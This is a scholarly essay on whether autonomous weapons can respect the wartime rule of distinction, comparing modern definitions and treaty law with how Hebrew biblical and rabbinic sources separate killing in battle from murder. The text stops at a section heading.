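# Can Autonomous Weapons Tell Combatants from Civilians? The Rule of Distinction in Hebrew Law, Modern Law and Software

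## What the question asks and how an autonomous weapon chooses a target

Distinction is the rule that parties to a war may aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. It appears in modern treaties and in just-war theory, the long tradition of moral and religious argument about war, where writers usually call it discrimination. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had simple ones for decades. As sensors and software improve, governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether such weapons could comply with distinction in places where civilians live, and whether anyone could show that they do.

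Suppose a unit launches a drone with a camera, a heat sensor and an explosive charge to search a stretch of road for enemy supply trucks and destroy any it finds. An hour later, a truck of the right size and shape comes along. The enemy army uses this model, but so do local hauliers, and this one is carrying families away from the fighting. Nobody is watching the video. It is far from clear that the drone could tell this truck from the ones its operators want destroyed. The international lawyer Sari (2026) uses a similar case in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, in which an operator tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles that match certain parameters and the weapon searches its zone for them.

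Distinction belongs to the rules on how people fight a war, which just-war writers call *jus in bello*. Separate rules, which they call *jus ad bellum*, govern whether people may fight it at all, for example whether a state is defending itself or attacking a neighbour. The law keeps the two strictly apart. Soldiers repelling an invasion may not bomb the invader's civilians, and an invading army owes civilians the same protection, however unlawful its war. The drone's software therefore has to sort what comes along the road, but it doesn't have to settle who was right to go to war.

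### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate its subtypes. Most of the debate relies on three definitions.

The American definition is the oldest. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the department reissued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). It applies to any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Engaging a target means applying force to it. A weapon still counts if operators supervise it and can override it, so the truck-hunting drone would still meet the definition even with a stop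 button. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, applies force in response to what its sensors detect and on the basis of a generalised "target profile". A target profile is a stored description of a type of target, such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a kind of military vehicle. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies because pressure or movement sets it off and nobody chooses the victim.

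The third definition comes from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. As Sari quotes it, the chair's draft of 5 June 2026 covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. The extra verb, "identify", could narrow the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes an earlier round in which some delegations wanted the definition to cover only weapons that perform all the listed functions autonomously. Several states objected that this would exclude a whole range of systems. For example, if a person or another machine identifies the truck and the drone only selects and strikes it, a government could argue that the definition doesn't cover the drone.

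The group's final report, from September 2026, kept the three verbs and added that the weapon must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) doubt that this narrows the definition much, because debris from a destroyed missile can also kill people on the ground. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript of the session, the chair explained that the wording depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. The report is not binding, and Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that a conference in November 2026 failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

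The truck hunter is an autonomous weapon under all of these definitions, which disagree about borderline cases. Lundgren and Wood think the American and ICRC approach, which they call the standard view, is too broad. It includes anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines, and they argue that, read literally, it could even cover a propaganda chatbot that picks its own readers and "engages" them with messages. But stricter definitions have a worse fault, because they can let a state deny having autonomous weapons. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and planned none. A broad definition does little harm when the question is about distinction. Landmines show the difficulty most plainly, since they go off under whoever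 steps on them.

Decision-support systems are easy to confuse with autonomous weapons. They recommend or rank targets for people but do not apply force themselves. If a program scans drone footage and sends an officer a list of probable supply trucks, the officer still has to order any strike. Sari concludes that the law on weapons applies directly to an autonomous weapon, because it is a weapon, whereas decision-support software informs somebody else's use of force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, disputes this boundary and argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would change which programs fall under weapons policy, but it would not make the families' truck any easier to recognise.

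The other closely related weapon is the missile or drone that flies itself to a target a person has already chosen. The Pentagon calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of them, that an operator has selected. The ICRC likewise does not count a weapon as autonomous if its only autonomy is in navigating or in locking on to a pre-defined target. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, mentions the American LUCAS attack drone, deployed in February 2026, which "navigates autonomously towards a target". That navigation alone would not make LUCAS autonomous under the ICRC's definition.

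The definition is harder to apply to groups of targets. If an officer identifies a particular column of trucks and sends the drone against it, the chair of the UN group would treat the column as a specific group chosen by people, and the weapon would fall outside the definition. If the officer sends the drone against "enemy supply trucks on this road", the officer has named only a category, and the drone determines which objects belong to it. Both orders might lead to the same strike, but a person has made a judgement about those particular vehicles only in the first case.

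### From activation to strike

People have usually done much of the choosing before anyone activates an autonomous weapon. Sari describes target selection in NATO doctrine as a gradual narrowing, in which staff apply operational and legal criteria to candidate targets until they approve some for attack. The weapon takes over near the end, partly because it carries far less processing capacity than a headquarters has. For the truck hunter, staff have already set the type of target, the stretch of road and the hours of operation.

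Next the drone senses its surroundings. Sensors measure physical quantities, and the ICRC gives heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals as examples. The drone detects a truck as a warm patch of a certain length moving along a road at a certain speed.

The software then compares these measurements with the target profile. A pressure mine compares only weight, and explodes if there is enough of it. A drone is more likely to use image-recognition software that scores each object's likeness to the profile and treats anything above a set score as a match. If several trucks match, the weapon needs a rule for picking one, perhaps the nearest or the one with the highest score. The drone then has to track that truck, updating its position to avoid losing it behind trees or switching to the car behind. Finally, the drone flies into the truck and detonates.

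Older weapons go through much the same steps. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed against airborne threats, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Without any operator input, it runs through a cycle that Sari describes as search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment (checking whether the shots worked).

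According to the ICRC, a weapon's performance depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, whether the sensor accurately detects what the profile calls for, whether the software and fuse respond reliably, and whether the strike lands where it should. In the case of the families' truck, only the profile fails. The camera may be sharp, the match correct and the hit exact, in which case the drone works as its makers intended and still kills people whom the law protects. A better sensor might detect warm bodies under the canvas, but body heat alone would not distinguish civilians from soldiers.

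"Choose" is therefore a loose word for what the weapon does. Some proponents speak of the system making a "decision", but the ICRC objects that a human always makes the decision to launch it and carry out the attack. Users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or precisely when and where. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge the lawfulness of every strike that could follow when they activate the weapon. Sari disagrees on the timing, arguing that nobody can finish verifying a target before the weapon has found a particular one. Both positions start from the gap between a person's last judgement and the moment a specific person or object comes into view.

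### Where armed forces use these weapons now

Armed forces have so far mostly avoided the problem of the truck. The ICRC reports that they typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as incoming missiles, military radars and warships. These are military objectives by nature, meaning that they are military in themselves rather than because of how someone uses them. Most of the weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC is campaigning for new legal limits and has an interest in presenting restraint as normal, but Sari, who disputes parts of its legal argument, describes current practice in much the same way.

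This record owes more to the setting than to the software. Very little civilian traffic behaves like an anti-ship missile closing on a warship, so a profile built on speed and direction can do well there without containing anything about civilians. On a road in a populated district, the same approach loses most of that advantage. Mines give some idea of the result. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and armed forces have used them with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons. The humanitarian consequences were bad enough that states wrote separate treaties to ban or restrict them.

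Military interest is moving towards the harder settings. The ICRC points to the rapid integration of AI into targeting, the development of swarms, and a wider range of targets and situations of use. It singles out "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to hit. Israel's Harpy is an early example. Sari expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of target in more kinds of place. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) mentions growing reports that autonomous weapons are already being used on the battlefield, but does not identify the weapons or their targets.

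### Three questions in one

Asking whether an autonomous weapon can tell combatants from civilians runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The question is whether anyone can write the rule in a form that a machine can use. The law protects the families on the truck because they are civilians, but a target profile contains shapes, temperatures and speeds. The ICRC thinks this gap can never be fully closed, because deciding who is a combatant or what is a military objective takes judgements about context and value that "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". If that is right, the most a programmer can do is find measurable stand-ins for the legal categories and restrict the weapon to places where the stand-ins match those categories.

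An autonomous weapon may misapply a sound target profile. If the profile is "tank of this model", for example, the weapon may still mistake a tractor under a tarpaulin for a tank. Such errors are more likely in war than peacetime trials would suggest. The ICRC notes that an enemy will try to deceive the sensors, feed them false signals or hack the software, and that autonomous weapons may also interact with one another in ways nobody foresaw.

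Part of the question is whether anyone can verify, before the weapon is used, that it will follow the rule of distinction. A drone might spare every civilian it meets even though its owners had no good reason to trust it. In the ICRC's view, using a weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain is tantamount to blind firing. States have been reluctant to specify what verification requires. Human Rights Watch reports that the final UN text omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. However, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparations, the chair says the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

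The Hebrew Bible also separates killing in battle from murder, based on the killer and the setting as well as the victim. This matters for autonomous weapons because a drone that struck only soldiers would satisfy the rule of distinction, but it would still be an open question who did the killing.

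## What ancient Hebrew law treats as murder and what it allows in battle

The King James Bible translates the Hebrew commandment *lo tirtzach* as "Thou shalt not kill", while most newer English versions have "You shall not murder". A soldier needs an exemption from the commandment if it covers all killing, but if it covers only murder, it may never have applied to killing in battle. The main task under the second reading is to define what makes a killing murder.

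### The verb in the commandment

*Tirtzach* is a form of the verb *ratzach*. The French commentator Rashbam argued in the twelfth century that this verb always means unjustified killing. Lockshin (2016) reviews the evidence in *Does the Torah Differentiate Between Murder and Killing?* In 1 Kings 21, for example, the verb describes King Ahab's killing of the innocent Naboth, whose property he then took. Hebrew also has broader verbs for killing, which biblical writers use for both Cain's attack on Abel and lawful executions. Rashbam's younger contemporary Joseph Bekhor Shor supported Rashbam's reading by comparing *ratzach* to the French word *meurtre*, which also applies only to unlawful killing.

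Numbers 35, the main biblical law on homicide, poses a problem for Rashbam's view of *ratzach*. Verse 11 sets aside cities for a *rotzeach*, a form of the same verb, who has killed someone by accident. Rashbam explained a similar verse in Deuteronomy by saying that the surrounding passage is about deliberate murder and the word carries over to the accidental case. That might also explain verse 11, but it doesn't explain verses 27 and 30. In verse 27, *ratzach* describes a dead man's relative killing the killer outside his city of refuge, yet the relative bears no guilt. Verse 30 uses the same verb for putting a murderer to death on the evidence of witnesses. The nineteenth-century scholar Samuel David Luzzatto tried to defend Rashbam's view by arguing that the relative, not a court, does the killing in verse 30. Lockshin accepts that the syntax permits this reading. Even so, *ratzach* would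 still describe a killing that the law authorises.

In the fifteenth century, Isaac Abarbanel concluded that the verb means "kill". Lockshin thinks it means murder in all but a handful of cases. Gerald Blidstein thinks the exceptions are meant to teach readers to abhor all bloodshed, though he agrees that biblical law authorises killing in war, in self-defence and as punishment. None of the disputed verses concerns a soldier killing an enemy in battle, so the verb can't show whether such a killing counts as murder.

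### How a court told murder from accident

Under Numbers 35, a killer could flee to one of six cities of refuge, where the "avenger of blood", usually the victim's next of kin, could not harm him until the community had tried him. In the US Catholic bishops' translation, *Numbers, Chapter 35*, the community judges by the object used, the killer's motive and the manner of the killing.

A person who strikes someone dead with an iron instrument is a murderer. Killing with a stone or a wooden club is murder only if the object could be expected to kill, so the choice of object is evidence of intent. Someone who pushes another person out of hatred, throws something from an ambush, or strikes with a bare hand out of enmity is also a murderer if the victim dies. It is not murder if the killer pushed someone suddenly without malice, threw an object without lying in wait, or dropped a stone on somebody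 he did not see, as long as the two were not enemies. Deuteronomy 19 adds the example of a man chopping wood whose axe head flies off and kills his neighbour. But if a man lies in wait for his enemy, kills him and then runs to a city of refuge, the elders of his own town must fetch him back and hand him to the avenger.

Someone who kills by accident must stay in the city of refuge until the high priest dies. He can't pay to leave sooner, because in this law spilled blood pollutes the land even when the killer meant no harm. If he leaves early, the avenger may kill him.

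A soldier's killing in battle can meet these tests for murder, because he strikes with iron, the person he strikes is his enemy, and he may well have waited in ambush. Read literally, Numbers 35 would make every successful ambush murder, yet the same books contain orders to go to war. Battle must therefore be exempt from ordinary homicide law, but Numbers 35 has no clause that exempts it. The nearest thing to a ruling comes from a story.

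### Joab, Abner and Amasa

After King Saul died, David ruled from Hebron while Saul's general, Abner, kept one of Saul's sons on a rival throne. The two armies fought at Gibeon. Abner's side lost, and a young soldier named Asahel chased Abner from the field. Sefaria's *Yoav*, an online collection of Jewish texts about David's general Joab, includes Abner and Asahel's exchange from 2 Samuel 2. Abner tells Asahel to go after somebody else, warns that he will otherwise have to strike him down, and asks how he could then face Asahel's brother Joab. Asahel keeps coming, and Abner kills him with a backward thrust of his spear.

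Later Abner changed sides. He came to Hebron to make terms, and David sent him away in peace. In the USCCB translation of 2 Samuel 3, Joab hears of this and protests to David that Abner only came to spy. Without telling David, Joab has Abner brought back, takes him aside in the city gate as if to speak privately, and stabs him in revenge for Asahel. Years later Joab also killed Amasa, who had led the army of David's rebel son Absalom. When the revolt failed, David had pardoned Amasa and given him Joab's command. Joab met him on the road, greeted him, and stabbed him with a sword that Amasa had not noticed.

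On his deathbed, David told his son Solomon to punish Joab. He accused Joab of killing two commanders, "shedding blood of war in peacetime" (1 Kings 2:5). Solomon had Joab put to death to clear his own family of guilt for the blood Joab had shed without cause.

Murray (2001), in *Under Yhwh's Veto*, infers from these passages that killings in battle belonged to "a sphere of their own". They were not crimes, they brought no bloodguilt, and a dead soldier's family had no right to avenge them. Abner killed Asahel in battle. Joab avenged the death as if it were an ordinary homicide, and because he did so outside battle, his own act was murder.

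Translators disagree about the key verse because its Hebrew is awkward. The version on Ascension Press has Joab "avenging in time of peace blood which had been shed in war", which makes the revenge itself the offence. That fits the killing of Abner well, but it fits Amasa's less well, since Amasa kills no relative of Joab's in the story. On either translation, Asahel's death in battle gave Joab no right to kill. David was hardly a neutral judge, because Joab had just backed Solomon's rival for the throne. But David's accusation would have carried little weight unless his audience distinguished killing in battle from killing in peace.

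Abner and Amasa were both generals, so a rule that only separated combatants from civilians would have allowed Joab to kill them. Peace protected them. Peace here must mean that killer and victim were no longer on opposite sides, because Joab killed Amasa during a campaign against another rebel. Abner's appearance had not changed between Gibeon and Hebron. A target profile of his face, rank and armour would have matched him equally well in both places, but an agreement with David made killing him at Hebron murder.

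Later rabbis were less willing to treat battle as a separate sphere. In the Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and debate, they imagine Joab putting Abner on trial for killing Asahel. Abner pleads that Asahel was a pursuer, someone trying to kill him, whom he could lawfully kill in self-defence. Joab answers that Abner could have saved himself by wounding one of Asahel's limbs. Abner says he was running and couldn't aim. Joab replies that he aimed well enough to hit the fifth rib. The exchange applies ordinary self-defence law, which requires using no more force than necessary, to a death on a battlefield. If Murray's separate sphere fully explained the law, Abner could have defended the killing simply as an act of war.

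The stories about David include other wartime killings that count as murder. OUPblog's *Is all fair in war?* cites the Amalekite whom David executed for claiming to have killed Saul, and Uriah, the soldier whose death at the front David arranged. The essay argues that the Hebrew Bible's concern with innocent blood in war appears mostly in these stories, not in its laws of war. That seems right, but the victims are again a king and soldiers, and their innocence has to do with treachery or loyalty, not with being civilians.

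The phrase "to shed blood", which normally marks a killing as a grave crime, is better evidence for a line based on the victim. Murray counted 33 places outside the books of Chronicles where it refers to people killing people. Only three, two in Psalm 79 and one in Joel, concern warriors in war, and in each of them foreign armies kill people who are not soldiers. Three verses are little evidence, and all of them complain of what enemies did to Israel or Judah. In Chronicles, however, God refuses to let David build the temple because of the blood he shed in war. Murray calls this charge astounding, since no other Israelite warrior faces it. At least one biblical writer thought that killing in battle tainted a soldier, even though no court would punish him for it.

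### Whom an army had to spare

Deuteronomy 20 has the most detailed rules for attacking a town. In the translation on Sefaria, an Israelite army must first offer terms of peace. If a distant town accepts, its people become forced labourers. If it refuses and falls, the army must kill all the males but may keep the women, children and livestock as booty. In the towns of six named peoples in the land Israel is to inherit, the army must leave no one alive.

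The rule for distant towns spares many people whom modern law would call civilians, but it treats them as property and lists them with the cattle. It also condemns men who never fought, such as a baker in a garrisoned town. Whether a person is spared depends on their sex and where the town is, not on what they were doing.

Deuteronomy 20 ends by forbidding an army to cut down fruit trees during a long siege. The army may fell only trees that it knows do not bear food, so a soldier who is unsure must leave the tree standing. The chapter has no matching clause for people. Medieval commentators disagreed about the rule's purpose. Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher who wrote the most influential code of Jewish law, took it as a ban on destroying trees just to make the besieged suffer. Nachmanides, a century later, thought it forbade only pointless waste and would let an army cut down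 trees to put pressure on a town.

In 1 Samuel 15:6, Saul warns the Kenites, a people living among the Amalekites, to leave before he attacks. They leave and survive. The reason Saul gives is that the Kenites once showed kindness to Israel, rather than that they are bystanders, and he goes on to kill the Amalekites who remain, including civilians. J. David Bleich, a scholar of Jewish law, concludes in *Preemptive War in Jewish Law* that if the Kenites had ignored the warning, Saul might have killed them with impunity.

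The prophet Amos comes closer to a general rule. In the opening chapters of his book, he condemns Israel's neighbours for how they fought. Ammon ripped open pregnant women to gain territory, and Gaza and Tyre handed whole populations over to Edom. He also condemns Moab for burning the bones of the king of Edom. Both the offender and the victim were foreigners, so Amos can't have been objecting only to harm done to Israel. He evidently thought some things were wrong for any nation to do in war. But he doesn't turn this into rules for an army, and neither does the story in 2 Kings 6, in which the prophet Elisha orders that captured enemy soldiers be fed and sent home.

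### The commands to kill everyone

*Herem*, the command to destroy a population entirely, is a problem for any attempt to find the rule of distinction in the Hebrew Bible. In Deuteronomy 20 it applies to six named peoples, and the stated reason is that they would otherwise teach Israel to worship as they do. In 1 Samuel 15 God orders Saul to kill the Amalekites, including children and infants. Saul spares their king and the best animals, and the prophet Samuel condemns him for it.

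Numbers 31 is as harsh, although the word *herem* does not appear. An Israelite army kills every man in Midian and brings back the women and children. Moses is angry and tells the soldiers to kill the boys and every woman who has slept with a man, and to keep the young girls for themselves. These are orders to kill prisoners, most of whom can't have fought.

For about two thousand years, Jewish interpreters have mostly tried to limit these passages. In the Jerusalem Talmud, Joshua sends three messages before he invades Canaan, offering its people the choice to leave, make peace or fight. This is a strained reading of Deuteronomy 20, which seems to reserve peace terms for distant towns. But it means that, at least in principle, those still in the towns have chosen to stay. Other rabbis made the command impossible to carry out by ruling that the ancient peoples had long since mixed with others,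 so nobody could identify a Canaanite any more.

Modern rabbis have explained the Torah's harsh rules of war by their historical setting. In *The Morality of War*, Navon quotes Shlomo Goren, a chief rabbi of the Israeli army and later of the country, who held that the Torah was severe with the Canaanites because they were cruel themselves, and that nobody may draw lessons from that severity for other wars. Abraham Isaac Kook, an earlier chief rabbi, argued that Israel could not have survived by fighting gently while its neighbours behaved like wolves. Goren's exception does not cover the order to kill all the males of a distant town, which does not concern the Canaanites. Navon notes that present-day authorities on Jewish law ignore this order. Rabbi Neria Guttel, who pointed this out, suggested international treaties as one possible explanation.

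These readings matter a good deal for what Jewish law permits today, but they are much weaker as accounts of what the biblical writers meant. Anyone who calls the Canaanites a special case accepts that the text commands killing them, including their children. A reader can derive something like the rule of distinction from Amos and the sparing of the Kenites, but only by deciding in advance that these passages outweigh Moses's command in Numbers 31.

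### Letting people leave

Later Jewish writers worried about killing the wrong people. Much of their discussion starts from Genesis 32, where Jacob hears that his brother Esau is coming with four hundred men and is "greatly afraid" and "distressed". Sefaria's *Jewish Military Ethics* cites Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, who explains that Jacob was afraid of being killed and distressed that he might kill others. Ematai (2023) pairs this with a midrash, a rabbinic expansion of a biblical story, in which Abraham fears that he has killed righteous people among his enemies. God assures him that in this case all of them were guilty.

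Commentators then had to explain what Jacob could have done wrong, since he would have been defending himself. One explanation, in Sefaria's *Civilian Casualties in Parshas VaYishlach*, is that in the confusion of battle he might kill a man he could have stopped by wounding, the same argument Joab made against Abner. In the sixteenth century, Judah Loew of Prague, known as the Maharal, suggested that Esau might have forced some unwilling men to come with him. He decided that Jacob could lawfully kill them anyway, because they shared Esau's guilt by joining him.

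Maimonides wrote a practical rule that an army besieging a city should surround only three sides and leave the fourth open for anyone who wants to escape. *"Just" Wars, "Unjust" Wars, and the Treatment of Noncombatants in Wartime* (Freehof Institute, 2023) traces this rule to a rabbinic comment on Numbers 31:7. An anonymous opinion there holds that Israel surrounded Midian on all four sides, but Rabbi Nathan says that one side stayed open, and Maimonides follows him. This humane rule therefore comes from a verse about the same campaign in which Moses has the captive women and boys killed.

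Nachmanides gave two reasons for leaving one side of a siege open. It teaches soldiers compassion even towards an enemy, and people who can run away won't fight as desperately. The rule covers combatants as well as civilians. Goren applied it in 1982, when Israeli forces were besieging the Palestine Liberation Organization in Beirut, and ruled that both must have a way out. *The Jewish Commandments of War*, a Future of Jewish essay defending Israel's conduct in war, reports that the army agreed and kept two main routes open, and that about 100,000 people left. The essay gives no military source for the army's reasons, so it is hard to say how much the ruling changed.

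With the open side, Joshua's messages and the warning to the Kenites, the attacker doesn't have to work out who is a civilian, because civilians can separate themselves from the fighters by leaving. But the sick, the very old and anyone the defenders prevent from going may stay behind, and a commander who treats everyone who remains as an enemy will kill them. The political philosopher Michael Walzer raises a different problem in *The Ethics of Jewish War*, an excerpt on My Jewish Learning. If one side of a city is left open, food and reinforcements can come in, so the city isn't really under siege. Taken seriously, the rule would more or less abolish sieges, yet in other passages the rabbis discuss them as if they were lawful.

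### Why killing in battle is not punished as murder

Self-defence justifies killing enemy soldiers in only some of the wars that rabbinic law permits. The law recognises commanded wars, such as defence against an attack, and optional wars, which a king may start to gain territory. Soldiers in an optional war are not saving anyone's life. The nineteenth-century Russian rabbi Naftali Tzvi Yehuda Berlin, known as the Netziv, looked for a broader justification in Genesis 9:5, where God tells Noah that he will demand an account for human life from every man, "his brother".

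*8 July, 2014*, a lesson from the Israeli religious college Yeshivat Har Etzion, translates the Netziv's comment on the word "brother". He read the word as limiting liability for killing to times when people ought to behave as brothers. He held that war is "a time to hate" and that nobody is punished for killing in it, because that is how the world works. As proof, he pointed to the optional wars, which a king may fight knowing that people will die. Nefesh paraphrases the same comment and adds that the king also risks his own people's lives.

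This is very close to the separate sphere that Murray found in the story of Joab. It explains why soldiers aren't murderers, but it is far less clear about civilians. *Acceptable Murder* (2013) reads the Netziv as holding that killing a non-combatant is still murder, whatever the weapon. The translated passage has no such exception. The exemption depends on whether there is a war, not on who is killed. To find the exception, a reader has to assume, reasonably, that soldiers still owe brotherhood to people who are not fighting. Guttel instead extends the Netziv's reasoning to bystanders whom an army kills unintentionally. He argues that a conscript who follows his king into an optional war is no more guilty than a bystander on the enemy's side, so if war excuses killing one, it can excuse killing the other.

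Bleich argues that if the right to fight came only from the law of the pursuer, an army could kill only aggressors and people taking an active part in the war effort, and any civilian death would be homicide. He concludes that war must have a separate permission that covers likely civilian deaths. He says he knows of no classical rabbinic discussion that treats such deaths in a lawful war as a legal or moral problem.

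Rabbis have long disagreed in the same way about Genesis 34, in which two of Jacob's sons avenge the rape of their sister by killing all the men of Shechem. Maimonides argued that the killing was justified because the townsmen had failed to punish the crime and so were guilty themselves. Nachmanides thought it was wrong. Navon observes that both assumed killing innocent people was forbidden. The Maharal held instead that a nation wronged by another may make war on all of it, including the many who did nothing, "and so is the case in all wars". Some modern rabbis rely on him to permit strikes that will harm civilians. Goren, by contrast, ruled that soldiers must not attack people who take no part in the fighting.

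Walzer accepts Bleich's finding with only minor reservations and calls the tradition "rather thin." He writes that the ban on murder would presumably rule out deliberate attacks on civilians, but that the question hardly came up after biblical times because there were no Jewish armies. The rabbis worked out few principles and tested them on almost no cases. Walzer has suggested that Jews borrow from just-war theory, which developed among Catholics, who had many armies. In American Jewish University's *Judaism and War*, Elliot Dorff replies that a Jewish ethic of war can be built from the tradition's own basic values. Dorff may well be right, but that ethic would be new. Rabbis as learned as Goren and the Maharal reached opposite conclusions, which is good evidence that the older texts do not contain a settled rule of distinction.

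After Israeli soldiers blew up houses in the Jordanian village of Qibya in 1953 and killed dozens of civilians, Rabbi Shaul Yisraeli argued that war is lawful only because the nations of the world accept it as a way of settling disputes. He used this to defend reprisals, and held that an army need not hold back for fear of hurting innocent people, though it must not aim at children. But his argument also restrains armies by linking Hebrew law to modern law. If the nations really agreed to give up war, anyone who started one would be a murderer. By the same reasoning, limits on fighting that nations actually observe bind Jewish soldiers too, but treaties that everybody ignores do not.

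### What a judge would have to find out

Under the Hebrew sources, unlike modern law, whether a killing is lawful depends on whether the war is lawful, because the permission to kill comes from fighting a recognised kind of war. To decide under these texts whether a particular death was murder, a judge would need at least four facts.

1. Is there a war, and were the killer and the victim on opposite sides of it at that moment? The judge has to know about truces, pardons and changes of side. Joab had heard that Abner left David in peace. How to judge a soldier who has not heard of the peace is a harder matter, and the story gives no answer.

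2. Who authorised the war? For an optional war, Bleich lists a king, the approval of a court of seventy-one judges, and the consent of the *urim ve-tumim*, an oracle worn by the high priest. Neither the court nor the oracle exists today, which in his view rules out such wars, while defence against an attack remains lawful. The kind of war also affects how soldiers must fight it. Navon notes that the duty to leave one side of a siege open applies only in optional wars.

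3. Who is the victim? Depending on the text, the judge may need the victim's sex, nation and home town, and may also have to ask whether the person had a chance to leave or came to the battle under compulsion. Whether the victim was carrying a weapon matters less often than a modern reader would expect.

4. What did the killer intend, and what could he see? Under Numbers 35 the same falling stone can be murder or an accident, depending on whether the man who dropped it knew that someone was below and wished him harm. The rabbis who put Abner on trial would also want to know whether a wound would have been enough.

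## What modern law and just-war theory require an attacker to decide

Under modern law, an attacker must know what kind of person or object the attack will hit, and often what that person is doing at the time. The attacker doesn't need to know who authorised the war, or the victim's sex or home town, all of which can matter in the Hebrew sources. Most of the modern rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but much of it is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

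Article 48 of the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* requires the parties to a conflict to follow the rule of distinction at all times. Other articles define combatants, civilians and military objectives in different ways, so an attacker must make several separate judgements to apply the rule.

### Combatants and civilians

Under Article 43, combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, which include any organised group whose command is responsible to that party. Combatant status depends on membership rather than behaviour, so an army clerk who has never fired a rifle is a combatant, and the enemy may attack him at his desk. Army medics and chaplains belong to the armed forces but are not combatants. The staff of a civilian hospital keep their protection even if they carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients.

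Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, and regular soldiers do this by wearing uniform. When the fighting makes it impossible for a fighter to distinguish himself, he remains a combatant under Article 44 if he carries his arms openly during the engagement, and beforehand while the enemy can see him deploying. If he doesn't, he loses the right to be a prisoner of war, but he doesn't become a civilian. The ICRC, in its guidance on civilians who join the fighting, calls it illogical to give irregular forces more protection merely because they failed to distinguish themselves. A uniform is therefore good evidence that someone is a combatant, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that he is a civilian.

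Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a *levée en masse* (inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms as an invader approaches). Civilians don't have to wear or do anything in particular, so an attacker can't recognise them by a positive sign. A population remains civilian even when there are some soldiers among it.

Civil wars complicate the decision because rebels often have no formal membership. The ICRC's guidance counts people as members of a rebel armed group only if their continuous function is to take a direct part in the fighting. On this reading, an attacker would have to know each person's job, since a rebel group's bookkeeper is a civilian even though a soldier who does the same job for the government army is not.

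### When a civilian takes part in the fighting

Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The drafters didn't define direct participation. After several years of expert meetings, the ICRC published its guidance in 2009 and proposed three tests, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation.

An act meets the threshold of harm if it is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects, where the law protects those people or objects from attack. Military harm need not involve violence. A civilian who clears enemy mines, taps the high command's telephones or tells attacking troops where their enemy is hiding reaches the threshold. Refusing to act as an informer does not meet it, whatever the civilian's motive.

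Direct causation means that the act must cause the harm in one causal step, or be an integral part of a particular military operation that causes it. In the ICRC's example, a civilian truck driver delivering shells to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, but one driving the same shells from a factory to a port is not, even though somebody will eventually fire them. The experts generally agreed that workers in an ammunition factory keep their protection, but they disagreed about people who build improvised bombs for an armed group.

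An act has a belligerent nexus, or link to the conflict, if it is designed to support one party by harming another. In its paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he does it for personal gain, the enemy cannot lawfully attack him as a participant in the war. If he does it to help the other side, he loses his protection while he is doing it. Refugees who block a road as they flee keep their protection even if they hold up an army, but people who block it to help insurgents escape may lose theirs. Civilians who use necessary force against soldiers who are looting or raping also keep their protection, because they are not trying to help either side win.

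Both thieves might cut the same fence and take the same rifles. The ICRC's guidance nevertheless treats the link to the conflict as objective, depending on the purpose of the act and generally not on the person's state of mind. Almost all the experts agreed that nobody can reliably judge motives in a split-second targeting decision. An attacker should instead ask what the conduct, in its circumstances, can reasonably be seen as designed to do. This test works fairly well for the roadblock if the retreating insurgents are in view, but much less well for the thief, because an observer would have to know who was going to receive the rifles. The ICRC's later paper includes intent among the things an attacker must assess, which seems to describe the problem better.

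The guidance is also not binding. The American lawyer Krebsbach argues in *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) that the guidance gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity and defines direct participation too narrowly. To make a weapon apply the rule, programmers would have to choose a side in this dispute, and in borderline cases their choice would determine whom the weapon killed.

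### Soldiers who are out of the fight

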